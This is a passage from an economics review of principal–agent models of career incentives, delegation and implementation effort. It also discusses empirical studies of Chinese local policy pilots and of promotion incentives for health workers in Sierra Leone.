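If the principal dismissed everyone who failed, a noncongruent official could expect −0.44 from a good reform and would keep the status quo. Only congruent officials would then reform, so the principal would know that any official who failed was congruent and would want to keep them. But if the principal forgave every failure, noncongruent officials would reform without any effort, just to get the post. If the principal forgives only some failures, noncongruent officials are indifferent between a good reform and the status quo, and they attempt just enough good reforms that both types fail equally often.

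Noncongruent officials now keep the status quo more often than congruent ones. If half of all officials are congruent, one who keeps the status quo has only a 42% chance of being congruent. So the principal now has a reason to dismiss that official, but is indifferent about dismissing one who has failed.

A principal who can use money can forgive failure more deliberately. *Paying for Failure in Expert Advice* (2025) studies advisers who avoid risks the principal wants them to take because they are concerned about their reputations. The principal can insure them by paying for failure, and a cap on payments can lead the principal to combine pay for failure with pay for success. In Liu's model, the principal can offer only the post, and forgives failures only as often as the officials' behaviour makes forgiveness worthwhile.

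### Officials who want the reform to fail

The tie can also return when noncongruent officials gain v from a failed reform and lose v from a successful one, as in Liu's adaptation of Maskin and Tirole. Suppose the principal dismissed everyone who failed or kept the status quo. A noncongruent official with a bad reform would lose the post either way, and so would launch the reform to gain v when it failed. Only congruent officials would then keep the status quo when the reform was bad. The principal would want to retain them, so the threat to dismiss them would not be credible.

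A solution again requires the principal to keep some officials who do nothing. Take v = 1 and R = 5, and suppose that an official can make either no effort, in which case the reform fails, or full effort, which reduces the official's payoff by 3.5 and ensures that a good reform succeeds. If the principal keeps one in five of those who do nothing, the status quo is worth 1 to a noncongruent official, the same as a failed reform. Noncongruent officials can then keep the status quo half the time and launch reforms that fail the other half. Congruent officials carry out every good reform and keep the status quo otherwise. Only congruent officials succeed and only noncongruent ones fail, so the principal now has strong reasons to keep those who succeed and dismiss those who fail. But the two types keep the status quo equally often, so the principal is again indifferent between keeping and dismissing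 those who do nothing.

### What holds in every version

In all these models, an official who keeps the post because of the decision alone has no career reason to work on carrying it out. This holds however the principal breaks ties and however much the official knows. Rewarding success gives officials such a reason, as long as they expect the principal to follow the rule.

The ranking of outcome observation and full observation is less certain. In *Accountability and Motivation*, congruent officials make a full effort when the principal sees only the decision and the result, but less effort when the principal sees their effort too. Liu lists conditions under which full observation would still lead to better policy, but the paper's assumptions about costs and rewards rule them out. In the later model, either kind of observation can be better.

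Hiding effort doesn't guarantee a credible rule either. The principal must then rely on results, but what the principal can infer from a failure depends on who attempts the difficult reforms. If congruent officials attempt many reforms that others avoid, a principal without a contract may have good reason to keep officials who fail.

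## A subordinate who carries out a project someone else chose

Liu's official chooses a reform and then works on it, but in many organisations one person chooses and another does the work. A minister adopts a policy that civil servants have to deliver, or a manager picks the method a worker must follow. The person choosing then has to consider how hard the other will work, and may do better by choosing what the other prefers.

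### An agent who doubts the policy

*Experimentation and Persuasion in Political Organizations* (Hirsch 2016) studies a principal and an agent who share a goal but disagree about how to reach it. Effort achieves more on a right policy than on a wrong one, so the agent works less when he thinks the principal's policy is wrong.

In a small example, exactly one of two policies, A and B, is right. The wrong one always fails, and the right one succeeds with probability e, the agent's effort. Success is worth 1 to both the agent and the person who chose the policy, and effort lowers the agent's payoff by e²/2. If the agent thinks a policy is right with probability μ, his expected payoff from working on it is μe − e²/2, which is highest when e = μ.

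Suppose the principal is 70% sure that A is right, while the agent is 90% sure that B is. If she orders A, he makes an effort of 0.1, and she expects it to succeed 7% of the time (0.7 × 0.1). If she orders B, he makes an effort of 0.9, and she expects it to succeed 27% of the time (0.3 × 0.9). She therefore expects B to succeed almost four times as often, even though she thinks it is probably the wrong policy. With these payoffs, she should order the agent's preferred policy whenever he is more confident in it than she is in hers.

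A bonus for success is a poor remedy for this kind of disagreement, because an agent who expects A to fail also expects to miss the bonus. For A to have a 27% chance of success, the principal would have to offer a bonus of about 2.9, nearly three times what a success is worth to her.

### Letting the agent fail

Hirsch's most surprising result is that the principal sometimes lets the agent carry out his policy, even when she is sure it is wrong, so that he will see it fail and change his mind.

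To see how this can be worthwhile, suppose there are two periods and both people see the first result. The principal is almost certain of A. The agent is still 90% sure of B, and he thinks only about the current period when he decides how hard to work.

If she orders A in both periods, he begins with an effort of 0.1. A success would convince him that A is right, but A will probably fail even though it is right. Because he worked so little, a failure is only weak evidence against A, and his confidence in it falls from 10% to 9%. She can expect 0.28 successes over the two periods.

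If she lets him try B first, it fails. Because he worked hard on it, he expected B to succeed nine times in ten if it was the right policy, so the failure cuts his confidence in B from 90% to 47%. He then makes an effort of 0.53 on A. The principal expects 0.53 successes, all in the second period, which is nearly twice as many as before. Giving up the first period is worthwhile only if the agent starts out at least 79% sure of B, because an agent who was less sure would work hard enough on A from the beginning.

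A pilot may persuade the subordinate with a smaller loss. Alonso and Câmara's *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* considers a politician who uses such a test to get more effort from a sceptical bureaucrat. In the example, other staff could spend the first period on a pilot of A. If a right policy passed the pilot half the time, the principal would again expect 0.53 successes, and a more reliable pilot would raise that number.

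In a 2016 article on the London School of Economics' blog about American politics, Hirsch argues that failure can change a person's beliefs but is much less likely to change their goals. An agent who dislikes the principal's goal may even sabotage a trial to make sure it fails. Hirsch therefore expects more experiments where people disagree about what works, and more of them led by the people who do the work. If a new police chief believes in body cameras, for example, a sceptical mayor should let the chief try them. Hirsch excludes fields where the stakes are too high, results are too hard to measure or events move too fast.

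Persuasion through failure can also go wrong. Hirsch mentions speculation that John Boehner, as Speaker of the House of Representatives, let Tea Party Republicans shut down the American government to show them that a shutdown was futile. They emerged bolder than before. Hirsch suggests that the two sides may have had different goals, or that the attempt at persuasion failed. Any principal who wanted to use the theory would face the same uncertainty, because a subordinate who makes little effort may doubt that the policy will work or may not share its goal, and the right response depends on which.

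### Keeping the choice and giving way

Bester and Krähmer (2008), in *Delegation and incentives*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their model, the principal can pay for success, and the agent's effort depends on both the pay and the project. They find that the need to motivate the agent makes the principal less likely to let him choose the project. If she cannot make him pay for failure (limited liability), she should never let him choose.

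The two results are easier to reconcile if we separate giving way from giving up the right to choose. Suppose project X is worth 80 to the principal if it succeeds, and project Y is worth 70. The agent gets personal satisfaction worth 20 if Y succeeds. The agent's effort e is again the probability of success, and it lowers his payoff by 50e². The principal can offer a bonus for success but cannot fine the agent for failure, and the bonus cannot depend on which project is chosen.

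With X, her best bonus is 40, which produces an effort of 0.4 and leaves her with 16 on average. With Y, a bonus of 25 produces an effort of 0.45 and leaves her with about 20. She therefore chooses Y, which the agent also prefers, so she gains nothing by letting him choose. If Y were worth only 50 to her, it would leave her with about 12 and she would choose X, but the agent would still choose Y if she let him. Keeping the choice is never worse for her and is sometimes better.

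This can change if the agent has money. With Y worth 70 again, the principal could promise him a bonus of 70, the full value of success, in return for a fee paid in advance. If he also chooses the project, he picks Y, makes an effort of 0.9 and is willing to pay up to 40.5 for the job. If she keeps the choice, a success with Y now earns her nothing, while a success with X earns her 10, so she would pick X once she had his money. He would expect this and offer less. Cutting the bonus to below 47 would make her willing to pick Y, but she could then get no more than 37.8 in total. Handing over the choice is worth more because it commits her to Y. An agent without savings cannot pay such a fee, so this advantage disappears.

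Hirsch's principal may give in to the agent for a reason similar to that of the principal who picks Y. But the source of the disagreement matters, because a bonus is fully effective on an agent who merely prefers another project and works badly on one who thinks the chosen project will fail. Hirsch's principal can also change the agent's mind, which gives her a reason to try his policy apart from the effort he makes today.

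### Ideas that only the worker has

Zabojnik (2002), in *Centralized and Decentralized Decision Making in Organizations*, finds that a worker's lack of cash can be a reason to let him choose the project. It may cost less to motivate him to carry out his own idea than the manager's, even when the manager is better informed.

Suppose a task can be done by two methods, each equally likely to be right. The manager's judgement is right 75% of the time and the worker's 70%. Their mistakes are independent, and neither knows what the other thinks. Success requires both the right method and hard work. It is worth 40 to the manager, and the hard work costs the worker 10.

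A worker who follows his own judgement is 70% confident, so a bonus of 14.3 will make him work, and the manager expects to keep 18. If the worker has to follow the manager's judgement, he is 88% confident when he agrees with it and 56% confident when he doesn't. The manager can't tell whether he agrees, so she must offer 17.8 to be sure that he works, and she then expects to keep 16.7. A bonus of 11.4 would make him work only when he agreed, and she would expect to keep 15. The manager therefore does best to let the worker choose the method, even though he is wrong more often than she is.

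The large bonus gives the worker, on average, 3.3 more than he needs to compensate him for his effort. If he could pay that amount in advance for the job, the manager's own method would bring in 20 and become the better choice, so his shortage of cash matters. Zabojnik's conclusion also holds if the two can write contracts based on what they tell each other, as long as using such contracts is not free.

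In the example with projects X and Y, the worker had no money either, but the principal knew which project he favoured and could order it herself. Here the manager doesn't know which method the worker believes in, and can use his confidence only by letting him choose. The case for delegation is therefore stronger when the worker knows something that others cannot easily learn. *Information, Authority, and Corporate Hierarchies* adds a third person, so that one agent gathers the information for choosing a project and another works on it. If nobody can write complete contracts, the principal can benefit from giving the informed agent authority over both the strategy and the other agent's contract.

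Delegation can be costly even if both sides want the same project to succeed. In Kräkel (2018), *Empowerment and the Dark Side of Delegation*, an agent who chooses his own task takes extra satisfaction in success, so he needs a smaller bonus. But he may be tempted to choose a task where hard work makes less difference, because the principal must then pay him more to work hard.

Ignoring the extra satisfaction, suppose that the agent succeeds 20% of the time without working hard, and that hard work costs him 10. On a good task, hard work adds 50 percentage points to his chance of success. A bonus of 20 is enough to motivate him, and his average net gain is 4. On a poor task, hard work adds only 25 points, so the bonus has to be 40, and his average net gain is 8. If he expects the principal to raise the bonus once she has seen the task, he is better off with the poor one.

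Kräkel cites two studies of banks in which giving employees freedom had mixed effects. In a 2009 study by Barrutia and colleagues, sales staff became more motivated when they had authority within clear commercial targets. But when they could also negotiate with customers and take risks, they made harmful decisions about interest rates and risk. In a 2014 study, Frank and Obloj reported that bank managers with discretion over loans and marketing used it to game their incentive pay, for example with generous discounts. Both studies concern bonuses. Over a longer period, a reputation for good judgement might have restrained the same people.

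### The same project, imposed or chosen

In the examples with Hirsch's two policies and with projects X and Y, effort depends on the project, the pay and what the agent believes, but not on who made the choice. The extra satisfaction in Kräkel's model is an exception, and it reflects a common claim in management and social psychology that people feel more committed to tasks they have chosen.

Sloof and von Siemens (2021) tested this claim in an experiment, reported in *Effective Leadership and the Allocation and Exercise of Power in Organisations*. Leaders or followers chose a project, and followers then decided how much effort to put into carrying it out. They compared the effort followers put into the same project, depending on who had chosen it and what information was available at the time. They held the project fixed because followers who had a choice might have ended up with different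 projects from followers who had none, which would have made a simple comparison of the two groups misleading.

Followers put efficient effort into projects they had chosen themselves and worked less on the same projects when leaders imposed them. But this difference persisted only for projects the followers would not have chosen.

The initial drop in effort supports the psychologists, since only the person who chose the project had changed. The lasting part of the effect fits the economic models better. A leader seems to lose little by keeping the choice if she picks what her followers would have picked anyway, as when the principal chose project Y herself. If she overrules them, she should expect less effort for as long as the project lasts. The experiment isolates the effect of delegation, so it doesn't show whether the prospect of promotion would make up for the lost effort.

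### When an order beats delegation

A principal who can force people to work may not need to motivate them. Liu considers this possibility in *Motivating Careerists*. The principal orders a reform without knowing whether it is good, and makes the official exert at least a minimum effort m. The principal's average policy payoff is then

2φmv − v,

where φ is the probability that the reform is good and v is what a success is worth. The alternative is to let the official choose and to reward success, as under outcome observation. With the values from the main example (v = 1, λ = 0.25 and R = 5), this gives φ(0.5π + 0.25), where π is the share of congruent officials.

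Liu concludes that an order makes the principal worse off unless four conditions all hold: officials are unlikely to be congruent, the reform is very likely to be good, the principal can enforce nearly full effort, and the principal cares little about who holds the post afterwards. The next table leaves out the principal's concern about who holds the post and shows how high the probability of a good reform must be for an order to be the better choice.

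| Effort the principal can enforce | Almost no officials congruent | Half congruent | Almost all congruent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 57% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 91% | Never |
| 0.6 | Never | Never | Never |

The example suggests that Liu's conditions are less strict than they sound in the proposition, because they can compensate for one another. If the principal can enforce full effort, an order is better than delegation whenever more than 80% of reforms are good, even if almost every official is congruent. The principal's interest in who holds the post also matters little here. If 90% of reforms are good and half of all officials are congruent, that interest would have to be worth more than six times as much as a successful reform to make delegation better.

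Enforcement is the one condition an order always needs. An order is worthwhile only if it forces more effort than a noncongruent official would make just to keep the post, which is 0.625 in the example. The principal must also be able to observe that effort. Because an order doesn't depend on what the official knows, officials have to work as hard on bad reforms as on good ones.

Liu suggests that preparations for a no-deal Brexit may have worked this way. According to Liu, Dominic Cummings treated support for leaving the European Union without a deal as loyalty, and promised extra Treasury money to get officials to carry it out. Liu says only that it is "conceivable" that he enforced the quality of the work through rewards and penalties, so the case illustrates the model but is not evidence for it. It could equally illustrate Hirsch's model. Jill Rutter, a former Treasury official, described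 Brexit as "an article of faith", and a civil servant who had worked on it for a long time described to *The Guardian* a dread of what no deal would bring. If such officials shared the government's goals but expected the policy to fail, promises tied to its success would have motivated them little.

### An expert judged by the client's work

Sometimes the person who recommends a project has their career at stake, while somebody else does the work. For example, an engineer may have to certify a change before a client can make it. The client's effort then affects the engineer's reputation, because people judge the engineer by how the project turns out.

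Lukyanov and Vlasova (2026, *Endogenous Vindication*) ask whether an expert will recommend more projects to a client if the projects become easier to carry out. Nobody, including the expert, knows how able the expert is. When an assessment is favourable, the expert can issue or withhold a certificate, which the client needs to go ahead. A project succeeds only if conditions are right and the client works hard enough. The expert cares about both the client's gain and their own future wages, which rise with their reputation.

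A lower fixed cost of starting a project never reduces the supply of advice. The client gains more but works just as hard as before, so a failure does the same damage to the expert's reputation. Making effort easier for the client can reduce the supply of advice, because the client then works harder and people are less able to blame a failure on poor execution.

Suppose an expert is equally likely to be able or not. Favourable assessments are right 90% of the time when they come from able experts and 60% of the time when they come from others. A project is worth 1 to the client if it succeeds and costs 0.2 to start. Effort e costs the client either 0.625e² or, in the lower-cost case, 0.5e².

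| | Effort costs 0.625e² | Effort costs 0.5e² |
|---|---|---|
| Client's effort | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Client's expected gain | 0.025 | 0.081 |
| Chance that the expert is able, after success | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the expert is able, after failure | 42% | 37% |

Success is equally good news in both cases, since it proves that conditions were right however much effort the client made. Failure is worse news when effort is easy. Suppose an expert has just one project to certify and is content with any reputation above 40%. Each percentage point below that is as bad for the expert as a loss of 0.1 is for the client. When effort is difficult, even a failure leaves the expert's reputation above 40%, so the expert releases the certificate. When effort is easy, a failure occurs 44% of the time and takes the reputation almost three points below 40%, for an average loss of 0.125. This exceeds the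 client's gain of 0.081, so the expert withholds the certificate and the client loses a project that had become more valuable.

In Hirsch's model, the same link between effort and information helps the principal, because an agent who has worked hard on his own policy learns more when it fails. In Lukyanov and Vlasova's model, that information harms the expert.

Lukyanov and Vlasova prove that the reversal can occur for any degree of patience, taking into account the expert's whole future career. It could not happen if the client's effort stayed the same when effort became easier. The proof relies on an expert who strongly dislikes risk and cares a great deal about wages, and they claim only that the effect is possible, not that it is common. The reversal also depends on the client needing a certificate to go ahead, because otherwise the client would not lose the project when the expert kept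 quiet.

While the expert withholds advice, nobody learns anything about the expert's ability, so the silence can last forever. Occasional public reports on the expert's routine work would eventually reveal that ability. But if a report appears in only 1% of periods, an expert who starts out silent will stay silent for at least 100 periods on average. The client still loses from this delay, even though people eventually learn the truth.

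Lashkery and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation without a Control Group*, describe a case in which more thorough work hides the adviser's mistakes. An adviser releases a project with a warning that the standard procedure may not be enough. The worker can use the standard procedure anyway, which fails if the warning was right and succeeds if it was wrong. Or the worker can choose a more intensive and expensive method that always succeeds but rarely shows whether the warning was justified. A failure under the standard procedure is good for the adviser's reputation because it shows that the warning was right.

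Workers can learn the standard procedure with little effort by watching their predecessor use it, but a worker who has not seen it must put in effort to reconstruct it. Suppose the standard procedure takes 0.1 units of effort, or 0.25 for a worker who has to reconstruct it, and the intensive method takes 0.7. A completed project is worth 1 in the same units. Warnings from able advisers are right 80% of the time, and warnings from other advisers are right 20% of the time.

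An adviser with a 30% chance of being able gives a warning that is right 38% of the time. Any worker will then risk using the standard procedure. If it fails, the adviser's reputation rises to 63%, and the next warning has a 58% chance of being right. A worker who knows the standard procedure then expects a gain of 0.32 from it, slightly more than the 0.30 from the intensive method, but a worker who doesn't know it expects only 0.17 and so chooses the intensive method.

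The adviser can exploit this difference. In the equilibrium that Lashkery and Lukyanov construct, the adviser withholds the next project after a warning has proved right. With no project to watch, the incoming worker doesn't learn the standard procedure. When the adviser starts releasing projects again, the adviser's reputation is the same as before the pause, but the worker chooses the intensive method, which seldom tests a warning. Lashkery and Lukyanov check that the adviser would rather release the project at once if workers kept the know-how, so the pause is worthwhile only because they lose it.

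The protection doesn't last forever, because occasional outside reviews reveal something about the warnings. If the adviser lacks ability, these reviews eventually lower the adviser's reputation enough that workers return to the standard procedure, though this can take a long time. Lashkery and Lukyanov establish the equilibrium with a numerical example and show that it holds when the numbers change slightly. They do not offer it as a description of any real firm, and the equilibrium requires an adviser who can stop a task by withholding the proposal.

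## Chinese local officials and policy pilots

Liu developed the model of a careerist official partly to explain Chinese local government, where detailed records let researchers compare the model with what officials have done. China has 31 provincial-level governments, 333 prefectures and 2,853 counties. Each has an administrative head, such as a mayor, and a Communist Party secretary. The Party's Organization Department manages their appointment, evaluation and promotion.

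Local officials have considerable freedom to try new policies. Luo, Wang and Yang (2025), in *Laboratories of Autocracy*, traced 115,679 policies from 2004 to 2020 through millions of government documents and found that 82% began with a local government. Because officials often move between places, the researchers could separate the influence of the official from that of the place. Differences between officials explained five times as much of the variation in policy innovation as differences between places.

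The central government also runs formal pilots. A ministry announces a reform, a few places try it, and the government then decides whether to extend it nationwide.

### Reforms for show

Liu took the idea of "face innovation" from Teets's *The Politics of Innovation in China* (2015), a study of why local officials adopt new policies when the results are so uncertain. Teets urged Xi Jinping's government to reward lasting innovations instead of superficial ones. Chinese newspapers have similarly criticized "face projects". Liu quotes a 2019 article that describes them as "flashy but superficial undertakings" that serve the official's fame.

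This is good evidence that such projects exist and that people in China regard them as a problem, but it doesn't establish how common they are. Newspapers pick out bad cases. Teets relied on existing studies and on data from the Local Governance Innovation Awards. Governments apply for these awards, so the data probably include too few of the reforms that officials quietly dropped. A reform may also be poorly carried out because the area lacked money or trained staff, not because the official made no effort.

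### Where the pilots took place and what officials put into them

In *Policy Experimentation in China*, Wang and Yang (2021) used 19,812 government documents to identify 633 pilots between 1980 and 2020. They concluded that most pilots took place in favourable locations, that local politicians made efforts nobody repeated when the policies went national, and that the central government did not fully allow for this when it judged the results. The journal version (Wang and Yang, 2025) keeps these main conclusions. In the 2021 working paper, pilots lasted 2.25 years on average, and the central government extended 54% of them to the whole country.

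The National Development and Reform Commission, which guides national policy, wants pilot sites to be representative. Wang and Yang tested whether they were by comparing income per person in the participating places with income elsewhere in the year before each pilot. The participating places were richer in 80.7% of pilots. The difference was statistically significant at the 10% level in about half of all pilots. The carbon-trading pilot of 2011, for example, covered Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and four other places, all among the most developed in the country.

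Political factors account for nearly half of this tilt. Wang and Yang estimated each prefecture leader's chances of promotion from age, time in post and rank, and found that a prefecture joined more pilots when its leader had better chances. When a new minister had once worked in a province, the number of pilots the ministry ran there rose by 28.8%. The central government also tended to avoid places with recent unrest.

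County spending is a rough measure of the effort officials put into a pilot. Wang and Yang compared a county's spending in the pilot's field with its spending in other fields, and with spending in the same field elsewhere. Joining a pilot raised spending in that field by about 5%, and by more where the local leader had stronger career incentives. When the policy later went national, counties that had not taken part in the pilot showed no such increase.

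Leaders with stronger career incentives also wrote pilot plans that differed more from those of earlier participants. Wang and Yang interpret this as effort, but an official who only wanted attention might do the same. Spending is better evidence of effort, though it doesn't quite match effort, e, in the models, because the county pays rather than the official.

### Promotion for joining or for succeeding

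In Wang and Yang's data, officials who took part in pilots that the central government later extended nationwide were 22.3% more likely to be promoted, while those in failed pilots had no such advantage. If promotion had been based on the decision to take part, both groups would have benefited. Promotion based purely on effort doesn't fit the data well either, since some officials in failed pilots presumably worked hard too.

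This is only a correlation, however, and a well-connected official might receive both a promising pilot and a promotion. "Success" here also means that the centre chose to extend the policy, and the same government promotes the officials. The centre rarely cancels a failed pilot and usually just stops extending it, so an ambitious official can gain from joining a pilot and perhaps risks little if it fails.

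Wang and Yang's data also leave out many of the reforms that worried Teets. A local reform enters the data only once the central government has endorsed it and begun to coordinate it. If an official launched a reform for show and then abandoned it, it would probably never be included. Promotion could therefore depend on results in national pilots and on appearances in purely local reforms.

### A pilot that works too well

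The rise in spending fits Liu's model, which predicts that officials work harder when their careers depend on success. But the model leaves out another purpose of pilots: the central government wants to learn how the policy will work elsewhere. The effort that makes a pilot succeed can mislead it about this.

Liu's main example shows how large the error could be. A congruent official with a good reform makes an effort of 0.875 if keeping the post depends on the result, and 0.25 if it does not. A success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure is worth −1, so the reform is worth 0.75 on average in the pilot. In a place where nobody's career depends on the result, the same reform is worth −0.5. A centre that judged the reform by its pilot would extend a policy that does harm on average, even though the official chose well and worked hard.

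The employers in Holmström's model avoid this kind of mistake because they subtract the effort they expect from the output they see. The Chinese government seems to subtract too little. During some pilots, counties received unexpected income from land, which Wang and Yang traced to the combined effect of local terrain and changes in national interest rates. If this income doubled in a participating county, the policy became 2.9 percentage points more likely to go national, although the money had nothing to do with the policy's merits. The chance of national adoption also rose by 7.1 points when a leader whose career incentives were one standard deviation stronger took over a site during a pilot.

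Wang and Yang estimate that a policy's effect on local growth was 74% smaller after it went national than in the pilot. Some of this drop reflects the choice of richer sites for pilots, and some the extra effort local officials put into them. The two are hard to separate because richer places also tend to have leaders with better career prospects.

One reform let counties deal directly with their province over their budgets, bypassing the prefecture. More than 1,100 counties joined the pilot between 2003 and 2013, and the first to join were much richer than the rest. Richer counties gained from the reform and poorer ones lost. Wang and Yang estimate that the gains and losses would have cancelled out across the country. The pilot later reached poorer counties, and the central government did not extend the reform nationally.

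### Leaving before the results arrive

An evaluator can reward results only if they appear in time, and most local officials leave a post within three years. In Luo and colleagues' data, a policy takes an average of 5.4 years to reach half of the places that will eventually adopt it. When the central government adopts a local policy, it does so an average of 5.7 years after the policy began. Most officials will have left their post by then, even if they launched the policy on their first day.

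The evaluator then has little evidence beyond the decision to reform and the early stages of the work. This moves the principal back towards the case in Liu's model where the principal observes only the decision. Inspections of the early work could help, but officials would then have most reason to work on whatever the inspectors can see.

Eaton and Kostka (2014) found this pattern in environmental policy, where short terms encouraged leaders to choose highly visible projects that would produce results before they left, and to neglect long and complicated ones. Their fieldwork from 2010 to 2012 included five months in five municipalities and eleven counties in Shanxi province. The study gives more detail than the newspaper reports on how leaders respond to short terms, but Shanxi may not be typical of the country.

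Luo and colleagues found that a policy spread 41.6% more slowly after the leader of the prefecture where it began left the post, and it never recovered its earlier pace. The drop was larger when the leader left without a promotion. The researchers conclude that officials promote their own policies elsewhere while they can still claim the credit. This explanation is plausible, although a departing leader may also take away knowledge and contacts that the policy needs.

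### Promotion after 2013

Luo and colleagues also examined what kind of record led to promotion. For each policy that began locally, they scored a prefecture by dividing the number of prefectures that eventually adopted the policy by that prefecture's place in the order of adoption. If 100 prefectures adopted a policy, the first would score 100, the second 50 and the tenth 10. A leader's innovation index is the average of these scores over the leader's term. A similar compliance index covers policies that began with the central government.

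| Leader's record (one standard deviation higher) | Chance of promotion before 2013 | Chance of promotion after 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation | 8.2% higher | No clear difference |
| Compliance | No clear difference | 7.8% higher |

The earlier reward lies between a decision-based rule and an outcome-based one. It was not purely decision-based, because launching a reform that nobody copied brought an official little reward. It was not purely outcome-based either, since a policy can spread because it is fashionable rather than because it works. The index also counts places that adopted a policy after the official had left, which the evaluators could not have known about. But the pattern was the same when the researchers instead counted local policies that had become national ones in the previous three years.

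The later reward is closer to a decision-based rule, because an official can adopt a central policy early and still carry it out badly. In Liu's model, officials under such a rule adopt the favoured policy whether or not it suits their area. Before 2013, a typical central policy reached about ten prefectures within three years. Afterwards it reached nearly three times as many, and local documents followed the central text about twice as closely. In a 2026 summary of the research, Luo and colleagues report that industrial policies from the centre matched local industry and investment 18% to 22% less well, and one result was wind farms in provinces with little wind.

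Along with the change in promotion, Xi set up new central bodies to direct policy, and the government began a campaign against corruption. In *The Evolution of Policy Experimentation in China*, Teets and Hasmath (2020) attribute a decline in local experiments to both recentralisation and the campaign. Luo and colleagues found that innovative officials were no more likely than others to face a corruption investigation, but the campaign could have made officials in general more cautious. Local economic growth still predicted promotion throughout the period, although less strongly in recent years.

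Teets and Hasmath attribute some officials' continued experimentation partly to their personalities and peers. Similarly, Teets, Hasmath and Lewis (2017), in *The Incentive to Innovate*, found that both officials' own preferences and the evaluation system affected innovation. This fits the distinction between congruent and noncongruent officials, since those who want a reform for its own sake need less career incentive to attempt it. The promotion data end in 2020, so they don't show whether the centre has changed its criteria again since.

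### The dispute over what to reward

Teets proposed changing the "innovation" category in officials' evaluations. Officials would earn credit for work that helps a reform last, such as giving an agency the authority and money to run it. Their promotion would also depend on the reform's long-term performance, even after they moved to another post.

Liu agrees that officials should answer for more than the decision to reform, but doubts that the centre would enforce such a rule. If the centre had seen an official choose well and work hard, it would want to keep that official even if the reform failed. Officials would foresee this and concentrate on satisfying the people who monitor their work. Liu therefore wants any reward for long-term results to come with enough local autonomy that the centre cannot observe the details of implementation.

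The objection is strongest when the centre must choose between keeping a proven official and appointing an unknown one, as in Liu's model. But promotion often means choosing among several proven officials. If two have worked equally hard and only one has succeeded, the centre loses nothing by promoting the successful one. It can then credibly threaten to pass over the other, although this depends on the centre being indifferent, as Liu's own outcome-based rule does.

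Liu's argument also holds only if the centre, having watched the work, learns nothing more from the result. If success also depended on talent, as output does in Holmström's model, a failure would count against even a hard-working official. The centre would then have a reason to consider results, though a weaker one than if it had not seen the effort.

Even if Liu is right about results, the other half of Teets's proposal could be useful, because full observation makes some officials in Liu's model work harder. There is also evidence that building up local agencies helps reforms last. *Temporary Leaders and Stable Institutions*, a study of low-carbon pilots in four Chinese cities based on more than 100 interviews, found that enterprising bureaucrats helped pilots survive changes of leadership. But officials might respond to the new indicators as they have to reform itself, by setting up agencies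 that exist mainly on paper.

Another problem with rewarding officials after a transfer is that the result depends partly on a successor. Luo and colleagues found that leaders who compete for the same promotions are less likely to adopt each other's policies, and a successor might be just as reluctant to improve a predecessor's record. Because the official who launched the reform can't control what the successor does, Teets's rule would motivate that official less than a result that arrived before the transfer. It would still be an improvement for an official who otherwise had no reason to work.

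Liu's alternative doesn't solve the problem of timing either. Giving officials more autonomy may make them bolder. Liu points to a recent system that requires local officials to ask for instructions and report before acting, which secures compliance but may discourage new ideas. But more autonomy wouldn't produce results any sooner, so the centre would still have to wait for them or leave officials in post longer. Hiding the details of implementation would also make pilots harder to interpret, because the centre would know less about how much of their success came from money and attention that other places won't receive.

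## Public servants whose career prospects changed

In the Chinese policy pilots, the effect of an official's career prospects was hard to separate from the effect of local wealth. Four other studies avoid much of this difficulty because something outside the workers' control changed their career prospects. Three are randomised experiments with health workers in Sierra Leone, tax inspectors in Pakistan and young state employees in China. The fourth uses a change in the retirement age of senior civil servants in India.

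Most of the people in these studies carry out policies that someone else chose. The studies can therefore test whether a career reward increases effort, but not whether it leads to better policy choices.

### Promotion for visiting more households

In Sierra Leone, community health workers visit families at home to give advice, check on pregnant women and young children, and refer sick people to clinics. They work part-time, for a monthly wage worth about $17.50 at the time of the study. A local health unit has about eight of them and a supervisor, who earns 67% more. When a supervisor leaves, one of the health workers gets the job. The head of the unit usually chose who, and about half of the workers thought a well-connected colleague could be promoted over a better one.

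*Promotions and Productivity* (Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta, 2025) reports an experiment with the Ministry of Health in 372 of these units, which had 2,009 health workers. In a random half of the units, the district health authorities promised to base promotion on the number and length of each worker's visits, and callers explained the new rule to the workers. In the other units, callers reminded the workers that promotion depended mainly on the opinion of the head of the unit. The researchers measured visits by asking a random sample of households.

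Ten months later, households under the new rule reported about 8.2 visits in six months, 22% more than the 6.7 reported elsewhere. The average visit was also 15% longer.

This rule was effort-based because it rewarded visits regardless of what happened to the patients' health. The workers had no say in policy. A worker had to outperform the rest of the unit rather than meet a fixed standard, so the incentive was stronger for those with a real chance of doing so. Workers whom the supervisor had ranked in the top three before the experiment made 38% more visits, and the effect shrank to zero further down the ranking. The increase was 45% where the supervisor was within five years of retirement.

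Only nine supervisors' posts became vacant in the ten months, so nearly all the workers were responding to a promotion that had not yet come up. At that rate, the average worker had well under a 1% chance of promotion in a year. This seems a small incentive for a 22% increase in visits, and the calls may also have increased visits by making workers feel watched or more fairly treated. Still, the workers with the best prospects responded most, as would be expected if they cared about promotion. The study was too short to show whether the effect would last once workers had seen who was promoted.

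The experiment also varied how much workers thought the supervisor's job was worth. About two thirds of them did not know the supervisor's pay. The researchers told workers in half of the units, again chosen at random, what supervisors earned, and compared their visits with those of similar workers in the other units.

| What the worker had believed about the supervisor's pay | Effect on visits, promotion by performance | Effect on visits, old system |
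|---|---|---|
| Lower than it really was | +23% | −27% |
| Higher than it really was | −21% | No clear effect |
| Correct | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Workers under the old system did less when they learned that the supervisor's job paid more than they had thought. In theory, this should not have affected their effort, because the old system ignored effort when deciding promotions. Deserranno and colleagues suggest that these workers resented the difference in pay because hard work could not help them get promoted. The workers do not appear to have spent their time lobbying the head of the unit instead, since half of them had never spoken to the head and those who learned about the pay did not report more contact. However, the evidence for resentment is indirect, and the researchers had not planned to analyse workers who guessed the pay too low separately from those who guessed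 too high, because they expected most to guess too low.

The new rule applied to people who already had the job, so the extra visits came from discipline. Career prospects can also improve sorting by changing who applies. In *Do-Gooders and Go-Getters*, Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2015) varied how prominently the Zambian government mentioned career prospects when it recruited for a new health post. The people it recruited by stressing career prospects made 29% more household visits. A lasting change in promotion rules could have both effects.

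### A better post for raising more tax

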